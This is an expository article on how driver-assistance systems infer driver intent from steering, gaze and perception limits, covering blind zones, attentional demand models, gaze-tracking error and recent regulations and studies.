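# Inferring driver intent under limited perception in shared-control driving

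## Why a driver's actions can mislead an assistance system

A driver-assistance system warns, brakes, steers or maintains speed while a person remains responsible for driving. To help, it has to respond to what the driver is trying to do, which it infers mainly from how the driver uses the wheel, pedals and indicator. Those actions also depend on what the driver has noticed. Since no driver sees everything around the car, an action can be a poor guide to what the driver intends.

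A driver in the middle lane of a motorway wants to move right to leave at the next exit. The driver checks the right-hand mirror, sees empty road, switches on the indicator and begins to steer. Another car is alongside in the blind spot, just behind the driver's shoulder, and a radar in the rear bumper has detected it. The steering movement is good evidence that the driver wants to change lane, but hardly evidence that the driver wants to hit another car. A driver who knew about the car would probably stop steering and wait. If the system adds steering force to make the manoeuvre easier, it works against what the driver wants by helping to steer towards a car the driver has not seen.

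Resisting the driver can also be wrong. The driver may have just looked over one shoulder, seen the car and judged that it was dropping back. Or a lorry on the left may be drifting across the line, and the driver may be steering out of its way. In all these situations, the driver's steering is much the same at first. The situations differ in what the driver has seen, which sensors in the steering wheel can't measure. A probability model can compare how likely these explanations are, provided that it allows for what the driver may have missed.

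Regulators have settled the easiest version of the case. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) governs the approval of cars that steer and keep speed together. It was issued through UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts the international forum on vehicle rules. Under the regulation, a driver may command a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and leave the car to carry it out. The command works as a request, because the system must not begin the manoeuvre if it detects a risk of collision in the car's predicted path. The system also must not begin a manoeuvre that it proposed itself if something obstructs the target lane, even if the driver has already confirmed it.

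That rule is easy to apply because the system does the steering and can simply not start. When the driver steers, two requirements of the same regulation can conflict. The system must aim to avoid a collision it detects, but it may not limit the driver's ability to intervene at any time.

### Intent, belief and awareness

Intent is what the driver is trying to bring about, and it has three levels. A goal is an end, such as reaching the exit. A manoeuvre is a step towards it, such as changing lane. A control action is a movement of the car's controls, such as steering right. This division follows one that the psychologist John Michon proposed in 1985. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, also uses it and calls the three levels strategic, tactical and operational. Strategic effort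 covers whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. Tactical effort includes deciding whether to overtake or change lanes, choosing a speed and checking mirrors. Operational effort covers split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration, which drivers make largely without thinking.

An assistance system usually works upwards through these levels. It measures a control action, infers the manoeuvre from it, and may then infer the goal. Each inference is ambiguous. A small steering movement to the right may begin a lane change, correct a drift to the left or make room for a cyclist. A lane change may lead to an exit, or it may only let a faster car pass.

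The levels also change differently when the driver learns something new. A driver who learned of the car in the blind spot would drop the control action at once, delay the manoeuvre by a few seconds, and keep the same goal unless the exit was so close that waiting meant missing it. A system that delays the lane change can therefore oppose the driver's steering while still serving the driver's goal.

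Belief is the driver's picture of the situation, which may be incomplete or wrong. Object-level awareness, or awareness for short, is narrower. It means knowing that a particular vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian is there. A driver who is unaware of the car alongside believes that the lane is empty. A driver may also be aware of a car behind but misjudge how fast it is closing. A warning light that signals only the presence of a vehicle helps the first driver but gives the second no new information.

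A third term, "informed intent", means what the driver would want to do if aware of the relevant facts that the system has detected. It is a working term, not an established one. In the blind-spot case, the driver intends to move over now, but the informed intent is very probably to wait. Nobody can observe informed intent directly, because it is what the driver would want in a hypothetical situation. It still depends on the driver's own preferences. A driver who has seen the other car, thinks the gap is wide enough and goes ahead is acting on informed intent, even if a cautious engineer would have waited. The engineer may have good safety reasons to build a system that blocks the move, but that system would not be doing what the driver wants.

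An assistance system needs some idea of the driver's intent to pick out the relevant facts, but it also needs those facts to work out the driver's informed intent, so it cannot finish one task before starting the other. *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, in which a car fills gaps in its own sensing by requesting data from nearby vehicles. On a motorway, a vehicle in the next lane to the left may hide others further left. The hidden vehicles make no difference if the driver means to go straight on, but they may matter a great deal if the driver means to move left.

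For the same reason, an assistance system needs more than accurate predictions of behaviour. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes a distinction some researchers draw between behavioural models, which can predict what a driver does without explaining it, and cognitive models, which set out the mental activity behind the action. These researchers think designing assistance requires cognitive models. The department adds that many American specialists would not entirely accept so sharp a split, since one model can combine both. Even if the two are combined, the blind-spot case supports the researchers' view that designers need an account of the driver's mental activity. Software that watched the indicator and the wheel would correctly predict the lane change, but a system acting on that prediction could still help cause a crash.

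### Sharing the controls

In shared control, the driver and the system both act on the steering, brakes or accelerator, either at the same time or by turns. Specialists often use the term more narrowly, and Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, noted that the field had little consensus on what counts as shared control. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, distinguish two levels of sharing. At the task level, the driver hands over a whole part of the job, for example by switching on adaptive cruise control to manage speed while continuing to steer. At what they call the servo level, the driver and the system both contribute to the same movement of the car.

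Two arrangements, haptic shared control and traded control, come up repeatedly in research on steering. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) defines haptic shared control as an arrangement in which driver and system apply force to the steering wheel at the same time, and the driver continuously corrects what the system is doing. In traded control, full control authority (the influence that each party has over the car's motion) passes back and forth between them. In the study's driving simulator, the traded version cut the system's authority to zero when the driver's torque on the wheel rose above 0.2 newton-metres, a light touch. The system's authority returned gradually, only after the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second.

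Readers of the literature may need to check which arrangement an author means, because Wang and colleagues swap the names in their introduction, using "traded control" for both parties acting at once.

When a driver steers toward an unseen car in the blind spot, a system with haptic shared control can push back lightly against the turn, so the driver feels through the wheel that something is wrong. Under a simple threshold rule, the driver's turn of the wheel stops the system from steering, even though only the system has detected the other car.

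### Kinds of assistance

SAE International classifies driver assistance partly by how long the system acts on the car. Warnings do not act on the car, and crash-avoidance functions act only briefly. Only automation that provides sustained steering or speed control receives a level from 1 to 5. A car with only warnings and emergency braking is therefore at Level 0, even if its sensors are advanced.

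| Kind of assistance | What the system does | SAE level | What remains for the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Signals a hazard, such as a car in the blind spot | None | All of the driving |
| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes briefly when a collision threatens | None | All of the driving |
| Lane keeping assistance | Steers briefly when the car is leaving its lane | None | All of the driving |
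| Steering or speed assistance alone | Controls one of the two continuously, as adaptive cruise control does with speed | Level 1 | The other one, and watching the road |
| Steering and speed assistance together | Controls both continuously | Level 2 | Watching the road, supervising the system and taking over whenever necessary |
| Conditional automation with handover | Does all the driving under set conditions and requests a takeover when it cannot continue | Level 3 | Staying ready to respond to the request |

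Most driving automation now on sale works at Level 2, according to George and colleagues. At Levels 4 and 5, the system no longer relies on anyone to take over. The person on board may be only a passenger, so the problem of interpreting a driver's hand movements largely disappears, although the car still needs someone to give it a destination. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

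An automation level describes the role that the design assigns to the driver, whether or not the driver performs it. Under the standard, someone who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. We therefore can't infer what a driver has seen in the last five seconds from the fact that the car is at Level 2.

The consequences of misreading a driver's intent depend on the type of assistance. A needless warning mildly annoys the driver, while needless emergency braking can surprise the traffic behind. Lane keeping assistance has to distinguish unintended drift from deliberate steering, which is difficult because a tired driver and a driver avoiding a pothole may cross the same line. Continuous steering assistance acts on its estimate of intent the whole time, so an error can build up into a tug at the wheel before the driver has decided to resist. When a Level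 3 system requests a handover, it keeps driving for at least several seconds, but the person taking over had no duty to supervise before the request. That person's first steering movements may therefore be based on very limited awareness of the road.

Assistance systems are also beginning to act on weaker signs of what the driver wants. UNECE distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver commands, manoeuvres that the system proposes and the driver confirms, and manoeuvres that the system starts after giving the driver enough notice to react. The 2024 text left the detailed requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. In January 2026, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), UNECE delegates endorsed rules that allow a car to overtake without explicit confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways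 and on the wheel elsewhere. The driver remains legally responsible throughout. ETSC objects that the rules blur the line between assistance and automation. Inaction is also weaker evidence of intent than a command, because a driver who does nothing may have agreed to the overtaking or may not have noticed that it was about to happen.

### From the visible road to control of the car

In the blind-spot case, the problem begins before the driver turns the wheel. The mirrors do not show the other car, so the driver missed it by checking a mirror instead of glancing over the shoulder. A system can estimate what the driver knows from what is visible from the driver's seat and where the driver looks. That estimate affects what the system infers about the driver's intent, because the same turn of the wheel means something different depending on whether the driver knows about the other car. Who should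 control the driver's car, and how firmly, depends on all of these factors.

An error in an early inference carries over into later ones. If a camera places the driver's gaze on the mirror when it was on the radio, the system will assume the driver knows something they don't, and may then mistake a blunder for a deliberate choice. Inferring what drivers know from where they look is especially unreliable. UNECE acknowledges in its regulation that driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement and cannot currently assess directly whether the driver is mentally engaged in the task. ETSC raises the same problem in criticizing the newer rules, under which the car checks that the driver is looking ahead.

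Drivers' plans also influence where they look. Someone who intends to change lane will usually check a mirror first, so a single glance to the right can be evidence of both a coming manoeuvre and what the driver has seen on that side.

### What the system misses

So far the system has had information that the driver lacked, but the reverse can happen just as easily. SAE International acknowledges that Level 2 systems cannot recognise or respond to some events, which is why the driver must keep watching the road. Vehicles block the view of sensors as they block the view of people. Some failures occur without any signal. George and colleagues simulated one in which a car overtaking on a two-way rural road followed a path that ran into a motorcyclist, as if the system had failed to detect the rider, and only the driver's steering could prevent the collision.

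This case looks much like the blind-spot case in the system's data, because in both the driver steers away from a path that the system has calculated to be clear. The steering is a mistake when there is a car in the blind spot, but it is the right response when the system has not detected a motorcyclist. A system designed to treat every such departure as driver error will resist the steering in both cases. Inferring informed intent does not solve this problem, because informed intent by definition includes only the facts that the system has detected. The system can instead treat the driver's action as evidence about the road as well as about the driver. A sharp turn that the sensor data doesn't explain may mean that the driver has made an error, or that there is something in the road.

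## What drivers can and cannot perceive

A car's bonnet, mirrors and roof pillars block the driver's view of parts of the road, so the driver cannot see a person standing in one of those parts, however carefully the driver looks.

### Pillars, bonnets and mirrors

A blind zone is an area around the car that the driver cannot see directly through the windows. The A-pillars, on either side of the windscreen, create some of the most troublesome ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has developed a standard way to map blind zones, the *Driver Direct-Vision Measurement Protocol* (2026). A tester mounts a camera at the driver's eye height and turns it through a full circle in steps of 15 degrees. Software then finds the nearest visible point on the ground in each direction. The tester does this twice, once for a man of average height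 and once for a small woman, who sits further forward.

Epstein, Brodeur and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal analysis of forward blind zone changes in popular vehicle models (1997-2023)*, applied the camera method to successive versions of six best-selling American models. The area a driver could see within 10 metres shrank in all six, by up to 58% in the SUVs and by 7% to 19% in the others. An average driver needs about 10 metres to stop from 10 mph (Claims Journal, 2025). Results between 10 and 20 metres were mixed. Six models are too few to show that cars in general have become harder to see out of, and IIHS noted that even the earliest version of the pickup truck had extremely large blind zones.

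Hu and Cicchino (2026) used measurements of 168 vehicle designs in *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles*. The averages below come from the preprint, Hu and Cicchino (2025). The blind-zone figure is the share of ground hidden from the driver within a quarter circle, 18 metres in radius, around the car's front left corner. The distance is measured from the driver's eye to the nearest visible ground straight ahead.

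| Vehicle type | Driver-side blind zone: average man | Driver-side blind zone: small woman | Nearest visible ground: average man | Nearest visible ground: small woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 29.0% | 30.7% | 7.2 m | 8.1 m |
| Minivans and large vans | 26.1% | 29.5% | 6.4 m | 7.8 m |
| Pickups | 24.5% | 36.9% | 9.5 m | 11.3 m |
| SUVs | 26.0% | 33.9% | 7.9 m | 9.0 m |

A pickup hides less ground on the driver's side than a car does for an average man, but more for a small woman. A system that calculates what the driver can see therefore needs the position of the driver's eyes as well as the shape of the vehicle. Nearly 90% of the vehicles behind these averages were from before 2019, so the averages may not fit new ones. They also cover only the ground, and an adult's head may be visible above the bonnet when the feet are not.

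Hu and Cicchino then looked at police-reported crashes in seven US states, where drivers sit on the left. They compared crashes in which a vehicle turning left hit a pedestrian with crashes in which the vehicle was going straight. Blind zones should matter more in left turns, because a driver going straight can usually see a pedestrian from further back, before the pedestrian enters a blind zone. As expected, the odds that a crash was a left-turn crash were 75.3% higher with a driver-side blind zone above 30% than with one of 20% or less. They found no significant association for right turns. One explanation they offer is that drivers turning right tend to watch for traffic coming from the left, so they hit pedestrians who were in plain view.

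A car's blind zones move with it, so a pedestrian who is also moving can stay inside one. Jagtap and Jermakian (2025), in *Vehicle blind zones and pedestrian safety at intersections*, simulated people crossing in front of 20 vehicles. In left turns, a pedestrian approaching from the driver's side spent an average of 1.7 seconds in the blind zone, compared with 0.8 seconds for one approaching from the other side. Pedestrians stayed hidden longer when the car was slower or they walked faster. The total area of the blind zone did not predict how long a pedestrian stayed hidden, so a system estimating that time would have to track the paths of both the car and the pedestrian through the turn.

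Mirrors leave a gap in the driver's view to the rear. Reed, Lehto and Flannagan (2000), in *Field of View in Passenger Car Mirrors*, measured what 43 people could see in the mirrors of their own cars. On average, the left mirror showed the road out to 14.0 degrees from the car's side, and the right mirror to 19.8 degrees. A driver looking at the left mirror can also see part of the next lane from the corner of the eye, but only back to about 45 degrees from the car's side, according to Flannagan, Sivak and Traube (1999) in *Quantifying the Direct Field of View when Using Driver-Side Rearview Mirrors*. Between these two limits on the left is a wedge of roughly 30 degrees that the driver cannot see without turning further.

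Pillars and other vehicles can both hide objects from the driver. The system can detect this by drawing a line from the driver's eyes to each object and checking whether a pillar or vehicle crosses it, but only for objects that its own sensors have found.

### What the eye takes in

Even with a clear line of sight, a driver sees most of the scene blurred. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) reviews about a decade of studies of where drivers look. Vision is sharpest in the fovea, the central 2 degrees or so of the visual field. At 50 metres, that covers a circle 1.7 metres wide, roughly the width of a small car. Peripheral vision makes up more than 95% of the visual field, which spans over 200 degrees from side to side.

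Experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane using only peripheral vision, which also helps them detect hazards. It is much worse at telling apart objects that are close together, an effect known as crowding. A driver may notice a group of people at the kerb, and even which way they are facing, without being able to identify any of them. Drivers relying on peripheral vision also react slowly when the car in front brakes. A system should therefore not assume that a driver knows nothing about an object they never looked at, or that they know what it is doing.

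A driver's "useful field of view" is the area from which they can extract information in one fixation, a pause of the eye on one place. Researchers usually put it at 30 degrees across, though some later studies extended it to 70. It shrinks with age and fatigue, and several studies have linked a smaller field to more crashes among older drivers. But Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that cars and road edges remain distinguishable well outside it, and that detection also gets worse with distance, which an angular width doesn't account for.

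Between fixations, the eye makes a fast jump called a saccade, during which the driver sees little. A change that happens during this short gap can go unnoticed. Normally, drivers notice a change because the object moves. When experimenters remove such cues, drivers miss changes to traffic signs even after being told to look for them.

Judging an approaching vehicle is harder than noticing it. Much of the visual evidence is the growth of the vehicle's image. For a vehicle of width *w* at distance *d*, closing at speed *v*, the image spans about *w/d* radians and grows at about *wv/d²* radians per second. A car 1.8 metres wide and 100 metres away, closing at 10 metres per second, spans about 1 degree and grows by only 0.1 degrees each second. At 20 metres, it spans about 5 degrees and grows by 2.6 degrees each second. Dividing the image's size by its growth rate gives *d/v*, the time left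 before contact at constant speed, so in principle a driver can judge this time without knowing the distance or the speed. In practice, the growth is hard to see while the car is far away, which is when a driver deciding whether to pull out needs it most. A motorcycle is less than half as wide as a car, so its image grows less than half as fast at the same distance and speed.

Curved mirrors show more of the road than flat ones but shrink the image. Laboratory tests and tests with stationary drivers have consistently found that people using them overestimate distances, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, in its *Synthesis Study of Light Vehicle Non-planar Mirror Research* (2010). A driver who has seen the car behind in such a mirror may still move out in front of it, believing there is room.

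### Looking without noticing

Drivers also miss things they look at directly. Crash researchers call these "looked but failed to see" errors. In a typical case, a driver waiting at a T-junction looks towards an oncoming motorcycle, then pulls out in front of it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos trace such errors partly to inattention, for instance when a driver is talking to a passenger or their mind wanders on a familiar route. Limits of peripheral vision may also contribute, because a car appears as a large moving block of colour, while a motorcycle blends into signposts, trees and road markings.

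Drivers are also more likely to notice things that seem relevant. In a change-detection experiment that the review describes, people missed changes to trees and buildings more often than changes to vehicles and signs. This tendency is mostly useful, but a driver searching a junction for cars may be less likely to notice a bicycle.

Errors in which a driver looks at something without noticing it are the hardest for a gaze-monitoring system to handle. A driver who looks at a motorcycle and notices it may make the same eye movements as one who doesn't. If the driver then pulls out, that action may be better evidence of what they noticed than the gaze record.

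Researchers disagree about how mental load affects what drivers see. The older account is that the useful field of view narrows, as if the driver were looking down a tunnel. More recent work suggests that performance drops across the whole visual field, including the centre, because two tasks interfere with each other. Under either account, a system should lower its estimate of what a busy driver knows about objects at the edges, but if the newer work is right, it should also be less confident that the driver is aware of the car straight ahead.

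### Knowledge that goes stale

What a driver notices starts to go out of date once the driver looks away. Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues (1967) modeled this in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving*. They assumed that drivers attend to the road only intermittently. Between looks, the driver becomes less certain about the car's position and about whether other vehicles or obstacles are present. When this uncertainty passes a threshold, the driver looks again.

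Senders and colleagues tested their model by having people drive with a visor that blocked the view and opened at intervals. *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving Revisited* (Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2016) describes the four experiments, two on an interstate highway and two on a racetrack. The experimenters controlled either the speed or the length of the blind interval. The faster the car went, the shorter the blind interval the driver could tolerate. Half-second looks were enough for an experienced driver to keep control. Senders and colleagues judged their model a fair approximation of what drivers did.

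Kujala and colleagues recalculated the results for one participant, J.W.S., whose initials are those of Senders. On that highway, this driver covered about 30 metres blind at any speed. That means two seconds without vision at 15 metres per second, but only one second at 30. They explain the pattern with a simple equation:

*U = D × V × T*

Here *U* is the driver's uncertainty, *D* is the number of relevant events per metre of road, *V* is the speed and *T* is the time without vision. The driver looks again when *U* reaches a personal maximum, so the distance driven blind, *V × T*, equals that maximum divided by *D* and depends on both the driver and how busy the road is. In the same researchers' simulator study, 97 drivers chose both their speed and when to look. The distances they drove blind varied systematically with the demands of the road, while the times without vision varied less.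 Experienced drivers kept their lane better over similar blind distances, but experience had surprisingly little to do with the distance people chose.

Poor visibility makes drivers look more often. In *Attentional Demand as a Measure of the Influence of Visibility Conditions*, six drivers steered through a slalom course and pressed a foot switch whenever they wanted a half-second view. They pressed it more often when wearing darker goggles, and the effect was stronger at 45 mph than at 30.

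These experiments measured how long drivers who were concentrating fully on the road were willing to go without looking. A driver reading a message may go longer. Drivers also look again when they feel uncertain, and that feeling may not match the danger. Suppose a driver checks the mirror, sees an empty lane and looks ahead for two seconds. A car closing at 5 metres per second gains 10 metres in that time, which can be enough to put it in the blind spot. The driver feels no more uncertain than if the lane had stayed empty. If a system assumes that a driver who checked the mirror knows what is in the lane, it needs to lower its confidence in that assumption as the seconds pass, and lower it faster in heavy traffic.

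### Where drivers look when the car steers

Someone steering by hand has to keep looking at the road, and automation removes part of that need. In a bend, a driver usually looks at a point on the road one to three seconds ahead, tracks it for about 0.4 seconds, then looks at a new point further on. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this gaze pattern depends on steering by hand. Participants travelled around a simulated oval track at 8 metres per second, sometimes steering and sometimes being driven. In some automated runs, the car replayed the person's own earlier steering, so the view was the same and only the need to steer was removed.

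The shift was small. On average, gaze fell 2.0 seconds ahead in manual driving, 2.17 seconds ahead in the replayed runs and 2.22 seconds ahead when everyone saw the same recorded drive. At that speed, the difference was less than 2 metres of road. Participants still followed points along the path with their eyes. Mole and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schnebelen and colleagues that found a much larger effect, with automation raising the share of long looks ahead during cornering from 4.5% to 32.3%.

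This small figure would probably be larger on real roads. The simulated world contained little besides grass and white lines, and participants were told to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Earlier studies cited in *What Attracts the Driver's Eye?* (Eisma, Eijssen and de Winter, 2022) found that drivers of automated vehicles glance at the road ahead less often than manual drivers do. *Investigating and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze* (Kotseruba, 2024) adds that people supervising a car are more prone to distraction than people driving one.

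Drivers sometimes have good reason to look away from the road ahead. Eisma and colleagues showed 20 students videos of a simulated motorway drive and asked them to act as if supervising the car. The students looked at the left mirror when a vehicle appeared in it and just before the car moved left. They looked at the speedometer when the road was fairly empty. Asking them to watch the speed or nearby vehicles changed where they looked. A monitor that only checks whether the driver is facing forwards would treat some of these useful glances as inattention. Because nobody in the experiment was steering, students who glanced at the left mirror may have expected the car to change lane without wanting to change lane themselves.

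### What the driver sees and the car does not

Automatic systems share some of the driver's weak spots. Hu and Cicchino cite earlier research in which automatic emergency braking reduced pedestrian crashes overall but not those involving a turning vehicle. In a left turn, the A-pillar may therefore hide a pedestrian from the driver just when the braking system is least likely to help.

In other situations, the driver understands the scene better than the system does, especially when another person is communicating something. For example, a pedestrian waiting at a crossing may wave a driver through. A system that detects the pedestrian but not the wave records a person by the road and a driver who isn't slowing down. It would record the same thing if the driver hadn't seen the pedestrian.

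A police officer directing traffic past a red light creates a similar problem. The driver watches the officer, barely glances at the light and accelerates when signalled to. If the system recognises the light but not the officer's signal, even accurate gaze data will mislead it, because the driver will seem to have been distracted from the light by a person in the road.

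## Tracking gaze and matching it to objects on the road

To estimate what a driver has seen, an assistance system first has to measure where the driver's eyes are pointing, which is called gaze estimation, and then identify what is there. At the distances that matter in traffic, an error of a few degrees can shift the driver's apparent gaze from one road user to another.

### From a face to an object

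Researchers often measure gaze with special glasses that carry a small camera near each eye and another facing forwards. Sharma and Chakraborty (2023), in *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding*, note that these are more accurate than a camera on the dashboard, but most need calibrating for each driver and they can be uncomfortable on long drives. A car on sale has to manage with the remote camera. Getting from its picture to an object on the road takes six steps:

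1. A camera on the dashboard or windscreen films the driver's face. Infrared lamps light the face at night without dazzling the driver, and they make small reflections on the cornea, the clear front of the eye.
2. Software finds the face in the picture, then landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the irises.
3. From these landmarks, it calculates the head pose, meaning where the head is and which way it is turned and tilted.
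4. It estimates the gaze direction as one horizontal and one vertical angle. Older methods calculate the angles from the centre of the pupil and the reflections on the cornea. Newer ones use a neural network trained on pictures of people looking in known directions.
5. A calibration formula converts the gaze direction into a point in the picture from a second camera, which faces the road.
6. The software assigns that point to a zone, such as the left mirror, or to an object, such as a particular cyclist.

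A person's line of sight runs at a slight angle to the central axis of the eyeball, and calibration has to allow for differences in this angle between people. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, fitted a separate formula for each of nine people, who sat a metre from a screen and looked at 25 dots in turn. The formula predicted where on the screen the person was looking from two gaze angles, three coordinates for head position and three angles for head pose, along with the squares and products of these eight numbers. On dots left out of the fitting, the average error was 0.38 degrees.

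Matching gaze to objects is harder on a road than on a screen because the objects are at different distances. If the road camera sits half a metre to one side of the driver's eyes, the direction to a pedestrian differs between the camera and the driver by 1.4 degrees when the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, and by 0.5 degrees at 60 metres. A formula that is correct at one of these distances is therefore about 1 degree off at the other. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works on the flat image and doesn't account for depth.

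Matching gaze to a zone requires much less precision than matching it to an object, and most studies of driver gaze have used zones. Zones are enough to tell whether a driver checked a mirror. But if a cyclist and a van are both visible through the windscreen, the zone alone doesn't show which of them the driver looked at.

### What a few degrees mean on the road

*TransGaze-Object* (Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty, 2026) cites errors of around 6 degrees for published methods of estimating gaze direction. Cao and colleagues' gaze model had average errors of 4.1 and 4.2 degrees on two public datasets of face images and 10.5 degrees on a third, though none of the three came from driving. For an object at distance *d*, an angular error of *θ* puts the estimated gaze *d* × tan *θ* to one side of where the driver is looking.

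| Angular error | Sideways error at 20 m | Sideways error at 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38° | 0.1 m | 0.4 m |
| 2° | 0.7 m | 2.1 m |
| 4° | 1.4 m | 4.2 m |
| 6° | 2.1 m | 6.3 m |
| 10.5° | 3.7 m | 11.1 m |

Suppose a pedestrian and a cyclist are side by side, 3 metres apart, and the driver is looking at the cyclist. If the system chooses whichever of the two is nearer to the estimated gaze point, it will choose the pedestrian when the estimate is off by more than 1.5 metres in the pedestrian's direction. If the two are 20 metres ahead, an error of 4 degrees in that direction moves the estimate by 1.4 metres, so the system still chooses the cyclist. At 60 metres, the same error moves the estimate by 4.2 metres, which is past the pedestrian, so the system chooses the pedestrian.

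With that error, the system can tell these two apart only within about 21 metres, or about 14 metres if the error is 6 degrees. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 21 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the system has little time to use the information once it can tell which of the two the driver is looking at.

Some errors will be smaller than average, and a purely vertical error won't make the system mistake one person for another standing beside them. Averaging over several frames also helps, because random errors partly cancel out. Most fixations last 100 to 600 milliseconds, so a camera recording 30 frames a second captures 3 to 18 frames of each. Averaging doesn't remove errors that stay the same from frame to frame, such as those caused by poor calibration.

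### Three designs from autumn 2026

Three methods published between September and November 2026 address different parts of this problem. TransGaze-Object, a model by Sharma and colleagues, picks out the object a driver is looking at without first estimating a gaze point. It receives a picture of the driver's face and the positions and sizes of boxes around up to 19 vehicles, people, signs and traffic lights. It compares features of the face and eyes with each box, gives each box a weight and picks the one with the highest. It can also answer "background" if the driver does not seem to be looking at any of them. Sharma and colleagues trained and tested the model on recordings of 35 professional drivers in the Indian city of Kanpur, who each drove for about an hour wearing eye-tracking glasses that supplied the correct answers.

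Cao and colleagues keep the steps separate so engineers can test or replace each one. Their software divides the road image into objects and regions, then scores each by how close its edge is to the estimated gaze point. It adjusts the score with a weight for the type of object, from 1.5 for a person to 0.5 for the sky, because drivers look at people more than the sky. The weight matters more when several candidates are about equally close.

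Shabani and Farhani (2026), in *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human–Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts*, forecast where a driver is looking when the dashboard tracker has lost the driver's eyes. Their model uses gaze and head movement from the last two seconds before the loss, together with images of the scene. It uses nothing recorded after the moment it is forecasting, because the forecast is needed in real time. Ten drivers wore eye-tracking glasses in a car that also had a dashboard tracker, so the researchers could check the forecasts against the drivers' real gaze.

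| Method | Data | Result | Tested on unseen drivers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction of the object (Sharma and colleagues) | 35 drivers; 373,488 pairs of face and road pictures | 59.5% correct | Yes, on three drivers |
| Separate steps, laboratory (Cao and colleagues) | 804 samples from people looking at still street pictures | 96.3% correct | No, calibrated for each participant |
| Separate steps, real roads (Cao and colleagues) | 28 drivers; 123,297 pairs of face and road pictures | 79.9% correct for road users, signs and traffic lights | No, calibrated for each recording |
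| Forecasting during tracking loss (Shabani and Farhani) | 10 drivers; 10.5 hours; 2,047 losses of tracking | Typical error of 10.5° with current scene pictures, 12.9° without | Yes, on each driver in turn |

The two road tests, which gave results of 79.9% and 59.5%, are too different to rank the methods. Cao and colleagues calibrated their method on 30% of the frames in each recording, using correct gaze points from the driver's glasses, and tested it on other frames from the same drive. Ordinary drivers don't wear such glasses, so a production car would need another way to calibrate. Cars also made up 96% of the objects in this test. The method was right 64% of the time when the driver was looking at a person and 47% of the time when the driver was looking at a traffic light. In the laboratory, where participants stared at highlighted objects, both figures were above 97%.

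Sharma and colleagues ran a fairer comparison between their new model and an earlier model of theirs, which estimates a gaze point and then checks whether it falls inside a box. On the same test pictures, the earlier model was right 51.0% of the time. The new model did better mainly because it was less likely to answer "background" when the driver was looking at an object, and it was hardly any better at choosing between objects. Both models mistook one object for another in 16% to 17% of the pictures, and in most of these cases the two boxes did not overlap. Small objects, such as distant pedestrians, were also harder to match than large ones.

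When a system checks whether the driver has looked at a motorcycle, the type of mistake it makes matters as much as its overall accuracy. It may give a needless warning if it misses a real look, or fail to give a needed one if it records a look that never happened. Sharma and colleagues' published counts imply that their new model named an object the driver was not looking at in 29% of test pictures, compared with 26% for the earlier model. The new model also named the right object more often, so when it named an object, it was right 58% of the time, up from 52%.

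Even that 58% is probably too high for everyday driving, because Sharma and colleagues left out many background pictures to balance their data. In the full recordings, drivers were looking at the background in 62% of the frames. If the model made errors at the same rates on the full recordings, only about 40% of its object predictions would be correct.

The weights that Cao and colleagues use can also produce false records of looks that never happened. The weights are useful for guessing what drivers are looking at, and adding them raised accuracy for road users, signs and traffic lights from 61% to 77% in the road test. But with the laboratory settings, the formula can count a gaze point on empty road as a look at a pedestrian if the pedestrian is within about half a degree of it. This makes it risky to use the formula to judge whether a driver has missed a pedestrian, because the weights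 are based on the assumption that drivers tend to look at pedestrians.

### When the camera loses the eyes

Reflections from sunglasses, glare on the face and poor light can hide the eyes from the camera. If TransGaze-Object can find only one iris, it estimates the position of the other, since the two eyes normally move together. If it finds neither, it relies on the rest of the face and the eye region. This can still work when the driver turns their head, but much less well when only the eyes move. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, calls these "owl" and "lizard" movements in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* protocol (2026). A driver who glances down at a phone without moving their head makes a lizard movement, and a system that cannot detect the eyes may record the driver as still watching the road.

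Large head turns can make the tracker lose the driver's eyes. In Shabani and Farhani's recordings, the dashboard tracker lost the driver for 8.5% of the driving time, or about 54 minutes. Such losses often happen during shoulder checks, mirror glances and looks to the side at junctions. In the blind-spot case, the tracker may lose the driver's eyes just as the driver turns to look at the car alongside. If the system treats missing data as proof that the driver didn't look, it will wrongly infer that the driver failed to check.

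Forecasting fills part of this gap. Assuming that the driver was still looking at the last recorded point gave an error of 22.2 degrees. The new model's error was 10.5 degrees when it kept receiving pictures of the scene, but these came from a camera on the driver's glasses, which turned with the head and may have revealed its movement. A camera fixed to the car would not reveal this. Freezing the scene at the last picture before the loss raised the error to 12.9 degrees. The researchers expect the error in a real car to fall between 10.5 and 12.9 degrees.

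At 20 metres, even the lower figure is an error of 3.7 metres, about the width of a motorway lane. The figures are averages of each driver's median error, so about half of the individual errors were larger. The forecast may indicate that a driver is looking left, but it can't reliably show which vehicle they are looking at.

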